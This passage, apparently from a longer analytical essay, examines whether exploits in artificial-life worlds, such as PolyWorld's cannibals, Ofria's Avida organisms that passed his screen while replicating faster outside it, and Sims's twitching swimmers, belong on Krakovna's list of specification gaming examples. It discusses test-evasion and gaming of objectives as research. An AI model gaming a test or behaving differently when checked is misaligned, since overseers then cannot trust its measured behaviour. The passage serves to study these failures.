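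Researchers can also expose a definition's weakness by deliberately building a world that meets it. Channon mentions that Chrystopher Nehaniv defined open-ended evolution as unbounded growth in a complexity measure, then showed that a trivial system satisfied his definition. Taylor describes a working model that Hintze used in 2019 to make a similar argument. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and walks across it, following a genome whose only commands are left, right and forward. Agents earn points for every square they cross, but a square is worth fewer points the more other agents cross it.

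The compressed size of the genomes grew exponentially, and so did the differences between runs. Hintze concluded that the model met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution, even though what evolved was underwhelming. He argued that researchers should stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake and work out what they mean by complexity and diversity.

Taylor disputes this. He thinks Hintze misread some of the requirements and that the model only explores possibilities fixed at the start. Its three commands always mean the same thing, and its world has no physics that could give them new effects, so no agent can discover an ability that opens up further ones. This is a fair criticism of the model, but it also fits a pattern that Cisneros (2023) describes in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*. Researchers propose a requirement for open-endedness, then have to refine it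 when new evidence appears.

If Hintze was right, his model met the criteria as written without producing what they were meant to capture. This has the same structure as specification gaming, but the criteria applied to worlds, and Hintze's agents, which were competing for points on a grid, did not deliberately meet or otherwise exploit them. Hintze built the model openly to make an argument, so it is closer to an audit of the criteria than to cheating.

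Sharma plans to automate this outer level of selection. So far, Genesis has used its complexity measure only to monitor runs. Sharma would give each world its own physical constants and let worlds reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain. Complexity would then be an ordinary fitness function, with worlds as the candidates. If Sharma still measures it by compression, a world whose agents behave at random could score very well, because random sequences hardly compress. To avoid this problem, Standish designed his measure to give random sequences a complexity of zero. Worlds that evolved to produce noise would be gaming Sharma's specification even in the narrow sense.

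## How published lists of examples treat these worlds

Worlds that earned a high complexity score by producing noise would be easy to add to a list of specification gaming examples, because both the score and its purpose are documented. Exploits from worlds without a score are harder to classify, but people who compile such lists have had to classify them. Their choices show how AI researchers apply the term to real cases.

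### Krakovna's list and its criteria

Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the 2020 definition, started the best-known list in April 2018 with 30 examples. She collected them from shorter lists by other researchers, put them into a common format and added a form for anyone to submit more. An archived copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. A later version, which circulates in a third-party copy titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, including some from 2023. Nine entries are new, six of them about language models, and none of the nine involves self-replicating programs. Two older entries are missing, though whoever made the copy may have lost them.

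Krakovna has written that she checks submissions against the definition and leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising. The introduction to the list describes specification gaming as "a somewhat vague category", but one covering behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". When the list had about 50 entries, she estimated that she had spent around ten hours on it, or roughly 12 minutes per entry including setup time. An entry is therefore better evidence of how a careful researcher uses the term than of a fully reasoned judgement about the case.

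Some entries unrelated to artificial life also fit the definition only loosely. In one, a programming error reversed the sign of a language model's reward, and the model learned to write obscene text. Laidlaw and colleagues used a reversed reward as their example of something that arguably nobody would call reward hacking. In another, computer-controlled characters in the video game Elite Dangerous acquired extremely powerful weapons, apparently because a networking fault let them combine the properties of different weapons. Neither version of the list identifies a score that the characters were trying to raise.

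Neither version includes Tierra's parasites, but three entries come from worlds where creatures evolve without being given a task: "Indolent Cannibals", from PolyWorld; "Playing dumb", about Ofria's Avida organisms; and "Evolved creatures - suffocation", from a 2018 computer game. An anonymous contributor submitted the PolyWorld entry, and the Avida entry came from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. The list's contents therefore depend partly on what people happened to send in, so Tierra's absence is only weak evidence that anyone considered and rejected it.

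### Where Lehman and colleagues put the same cases

Krakovna had at least one source that described Tierra's parasites, the Lehman collection, which 14 of the list's 62 entries cite. The collection sorts its anecdotes into four categories, and all 14 entries come from two of them. Seven are cases of "misspecified fitness functions", in which the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenters intended. The other seven are cases of "unintended debugging", in which evolution exploited an unknown fault in software or hardware. The two unused categories cover legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations and "convergence with biology", meaning results that resemble those found in nature.

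Lehman and colleagues wrote the one publication that describes both cases in detail. They put Tierra's parasites under convergence with biology and the organisms that passed Ofria's screen under misspecified fitness functions. In their closing discussion, they connect only the misspecified fitness functions with reward hacking and AI safety.

However, an example can belong under "convergence with biology" because it resembles nature, even if something went wrong. The category also includes Avida organisms that doubled their genomes because of an accident in their copying loop. An ordinary Avida organism copies one instruction, checks whether it has reached the end of its code, and repeats. A mutation could add a second copying instruction to the loop, so that the organism copied two instructions before each check. If such an organism had 51 instructions, it would copy the 51st and then one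 more before checking, so it would miss the end and carry on. After a second pass it would have copied 102 instructions, an even number, so the check would succeed and the offspring would be twice as long as the parent.

The researchers noticed this only when reviewers of a paper pointed out that the data fell into two groups. Lehman and colleagues call the mechanism "unanticipated (and unintended)", which would also describe many entries on Krakovna's list. Like Tierra's 72etq, these organisms depended on a quirk of counting, but their extra length was real code rather than empty space.

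The same category includes "bloat", which appeared when researchers used ordinary fitness functions to evolve computer programs. The programs filled up with junk code, which made random changes less likely to hit anything important, so their offspring were more likely to work. The researchers wanted better programs, but bloat slowed both the computer and further improvement. Bloated programs didn't game the fitness function, since they scored no better than lean ones. They show that even in a world with a fitness function, evolution can disappoint a designer for reasons that have little to do with how programs are scored.

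The two collections classify at least one case differently. The engineer Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip until it could tell two tones apart. Some parts that weren't connected to the main circuit were still necessary for the chip to work well. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, because the chip did what Thompson wanted. Krakovna's list includes it as specification gaming, and the later version lists a connected circuit as the intended goal. Whether the result counts as gaming depends on whether being connected was part of the goal or only something an engineer would have assumed.

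### PolyWorld and its free energy

Yaeger, who made the cannibals' world, describes it in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*. PolyWorld is a plain on which food grows and creatures with small neural networks for brains move about. Each creature sees a strip of coloured pixels and can do seven things: eat, mate, fight, move, turn, narrow or widen its view, and brighten part of its body. Everything it does uses energy, including running its neural network, and it has to eat to replace that energy.

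When two overlapping creatures in PolyWorld both try to mate, the software combines their genes, adds mutations and builds the child, whereas Tierra's programs copy themselves. Yaeger acknowledged that some people would not call PolyWorld's process self-reproduction, but replied that Tierra's organisms also depend on a built-in copying instruction.

He designed the world to allow predation. Each creature has two stores of energy, one for health and one for its value as food. An attack reduces only the health store. When that reaches zero, the creature dies and becomes a piece of food containing whatever is left in the other store, which can still be a good meal for its killer.

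In early versions, newborns also started life with energy that their parents had not supplied. Groups of creatures evolved that hardly travelled. They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with and killed one another, and ate the dead. Yaeger called them "indolent cannibals" and wrote that they were exploiting "an essentially free energy source".

An example with invented numbers shows why the rule mattered. Suppose a newborn starts with 100 units of energy, and the colony uses 20 units to conceive and later kill it. If the 100 units come from nowhere, the colony can gain 80 units by eating the child. If both parents have to give up 50 units each, the colony loses 20 units on every child it eats and has to find other food to survive.

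Yaeger changed the rule so that each parent gives some of its remaining energy to the child. A gene sets the fraction, and the child starts with the sum of the two contributions. After this change, the cannibals appeared only in occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world, where creatures that moved badly tended to collect.

Yaeger also tested whether the behaviour's advantage came from cannibalism, by running the world so that the dead left no food. Sedentary colonies still evolved, so he concluded that their main advantage was a ready supply of mates. The entry on Krakovna's list instead describes a species that mated mostly to produce children it could eat. Yaeger's test doesn't rule out a role for free energy, though. If newborns still received energy from nowhere in those runs, they could have lived and mated on it without being eaten, and he doesn't report which rule for newborns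 applied.

### What Yaeger wanted, and whether the cannibals gamed it

Yaeger said he built PolyWorld to find out whether complex survival behaviour could emerge without anyone programming it, to make artificial life as close as possible to real life, and to explore artificial life as a route to artificial intelligence. The cannibals contributed little to the first aim, since their behaviour was simple and didn't require them to see. But in other runs, creatures evolved to flee from attackers, fight back, slow down to graze, circle food and follow one another, and Yaeger considered the aim achieved. He also found the simpler behaviours useful as a reminder that animals may gather in one place for no sophisticated reason.

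The later version of Krakovna's list states an "intended goal" for nearly every entry and a "misspecified goal" for most. *Goal Misgeneralisation* gives the cannibals' intended goal as "Survive and reproduce, in a biologically plausible manner". The misspecified goal is to survive and reproduce in a world where giving birth takes no energy. Yaeger didn't set his creatures either goal. The phrase about plausibility fits his wish to imitate real life, but these colonies were implausible because of where their energy came from. Many real animals eat their young, but none gets more energy from doing so than went into producing them.

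PolyWorld sometimes scored its creatures, which neither version of the list mentions. Until a population could sustain itself by mating, the software could add new creatures whenever too few were alive. Some were random, some were children of the highest-scoring creatures, and occasionally the software brought back the best creature ever recorded. The score rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and having energy left at death. Once a population could sustain itself, there was, in Yaeger's words, "no fitness function except survival".

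Sedentary cannibals would probably have scored well for eating and mating and badly for moving. If the score helped to establish them, that stage of a run could have involved specification gaming in the narrow sense. But Yaeger doesn't report that the score helped, and some populations sustained themselves from the start without any replacements bred by score.

The better case for calling the cannibals specification gaming rests on the energy rule. Yaeger wanted energy to balance. PolyWorld plotted the difference between the energy that entered the world as food and the energy that left it, and he described this plot as an important gauge of a run, which should settle at zero if energy was conserved. But the rule as written gave newborns energy without taking it from anyone, and the cannibals lived on that extra energy. This is specification gaming only in the broad sense, because nobody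 had set the cannibals an objective once the start-up score was no longer in use. They used the energy rule in a way that defeated its purpose, as 72etq did with a rule about processor time.

### The suffocating creatures

The suffocation entry is much harder to assess. It cites a 2018 update on the development of a game that simulates evolution, and *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes one line from the update. The programmer, Schumacher, had removed "a survival strategy where creatures could gain energy by suffocating themselves". Readers can't tell from this line how suffocating produced energy, how often the strategy evolved or what the rule was supposed to do.

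Suffocation was presumably supposed to harm creatures, but the main evidence is that the programmer removed the strategy, and programmers also remove things from games because players find them dull or unfair. If harm was intended, the literal specification was a rule that gave creatures energy under some condition connected with suffocating, and the intended outcome was a world in which suffocating hurt them. The verdict would then be the same as for PolyWorld's cannibals.

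In the later version, the entry's description of the behaviour repeats the story of PolyWorld's cannibals almost word for word and adds that a bug was responsible. Someone evidently pasted the text into the wrong place. A reader who relied on that version would count the same behaviour twice and learn nothing about suffocation.

### Ofria's organisms on the list

"Playing dumb" is the only artificial life entry that counts as gaming even in the narrow sense, because Ofria had added a test. The literal specification was his screen against mutants that replicated faster, and the intended outcome was a steady replication rate. The organisms passed the screen while getting faster outside it. The list cites the 2001 study of survival of the flattest as the original source, but the details come from Ofria's later account.

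The later version describes this case differently from the cannibals. It gives the intended goal for Ofria's organisms as the researcher's own goal, to eliminate mutations that made them replicate faster, but for the cannibals it gives something the creatures themselves were supposed to do. If the compilers had described PolyWorld the way they described Avida, the intended goal would have been to keep energy in balance, and the misspecified part would have been the rule that newborns start with energy their parents didn't provide. That description would be easier to defend, because it doesn't attribute to Yaeger's creatures an objective he never gave them.

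### The case for listing them

A designer can learn the same lesson from a faulty rule whether or not the world has a score. Free energy, for example, appears in several entries besides the cannibals. Lehman and colleagues describe Karl Sims's attempt in the 1990s to evolve simulated swimmers. His simulator calculated motion in small steps, and its errors accumulated when a body part moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts and gained speed from these errors.

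Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps without the software detecting a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells back out, which moved the robots along. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator set its time steps.

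These robots had a score and Yaeger's cannibals had none for most of their existence, but both designers had left a source of energy that didn't draw on anything else in the world. They both fixed the problem by changing the world. Someone building a new simulation would benefit from reading about both cases, and would have little reason to care which one used a fitness function.

Krakovna's use of the list also favours including these worlds, since examples like the cannibals support the argument she makes with it. People who hear about a single exploit often answer that the designer should just close that loophole. She has found a long list more persuasive, because it shows how many different loopholes there are and how hard it would be to anticipate them all.

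The lesson differs in one respect, because a suspiciously good score can alert a designer to a problem. When Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, some appeared to jump nearly ten times as well as before, but when he watched them he found that they were somersaulting instead. Robert Feldt became suspicious when his program for braking aircraft produced almost perfect solutions almost immediately. A world without a score lacks this warning, so its designer has to watch the creatures or monitor something else, as Yaeger did with energy.

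### The case against

Most people consult the list to learn what happens when a system optimises an objective that somebody wrote down, and the argument against including these cases is that they are evidence of something else. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification gaming as happening after a human designer has specified an objective function. By that description, PolyWorld's cannibals are instead evidence that evolution will use whatever a world makes available.

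Including these cases also makes it hard to say why others are missing. If a creature that lives on an unintended source of energy belongs on the list, someone could argue that so do a parasite that lives on an unintended source of copying code, the Avida organisms that doubled their genomes, and perhaps most of what surprises people who study artificial life. Krakovna tries to prevent this by excluding mere surprises, but a behaviour is more than a surprise only if it defeated some purpose. In a world without a score, the person compiling the list often has to supply that purpose, which is apparently why two entries in the later version have the same intended goal.

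Including an exploit only if the designer stopped it would reproduce the list's choices fairly well. Yaeger made parents give up energy to have children, Schumacher removed the suffocation strategy, and Ofria kept changing his screen until it worked. Ray, by contrast, left parasites alone and even used one to start new runs. But this rule would also include the mutants that filled Tierra with empty cells, which Ray prevented although they were probably just broken. If a designer stopped a behaviour, that is good evidence that it was unwelcome, but weaker evidence that it gamed an objective.

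Including the cannibals and the suffocating creatures does little practical harm. Without them, the archived version of the list would still have 60 entries, and the argument that loopholes are hard to anticipate would be just as strong. The harm is greater for anyone who uses the list to study how scores affect behaviour, or who takes the two entries as proof that self-replication is an objective.

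### A separate label

One remedy would be to keep these cases under a separate label, such as "exploit of a world's rules". Krakovna has already suggested dividing the list into behaviour that exploits a badly designed reward function and behaviour that exploits a faulty implementation of one. The cannibals fit neither group, since both require a reward function. The category for broken environmental constraints in *AI Finds A Way* comes closer, but it also assumes an objective.

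A separate label would cause a problem of its own, because exploiting a world's rules and having a score are not alternatives. By a rough count, about a third of the 62 entries involve a fault in a simulator, a game or a learned model of the world, and nearly all of these also involve a score. Sims's twitching swimmers would belong under both headings. It would be clearer to record two facts about each case, whether there was a score or test, and what the behaviour exploited:

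| | Exploited the score or test itself | Exploited the world's rules |
|---|---|---|
| World with a score or test | The robot arm that flipped its block; Ofria's organisms | Sims's twitching swimmers; Cheney's soft robots |
| World without one | Not possible | PolyWorld's cannibals after start-up; probably the suffocating creatures; 72etq |

The cell marked "not possible" is the reason to keep the two facts separate. Readers who want to know how systems exploit scores can ignore the bottom row, and those designing a simulation can use the whole right-hand column.

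Such a scheme would still need an admission test, or the bottom row would fill up with every unforeseen behaviour in artificial life. The most workable test requires a rule, a purpose that the designer stated or clearly acted on, and behaviour that used the rule while defeating that purpose. Tierra's parasites would stay off the list, because they defeated no purpose that Ray had for label matching or memory protection. The cannibals would stay on it, and the suffocating creatures would need better documentation. 72etq, which is in neither version of the list, would qualify because of what Ray wrote about the size-neutral setting.
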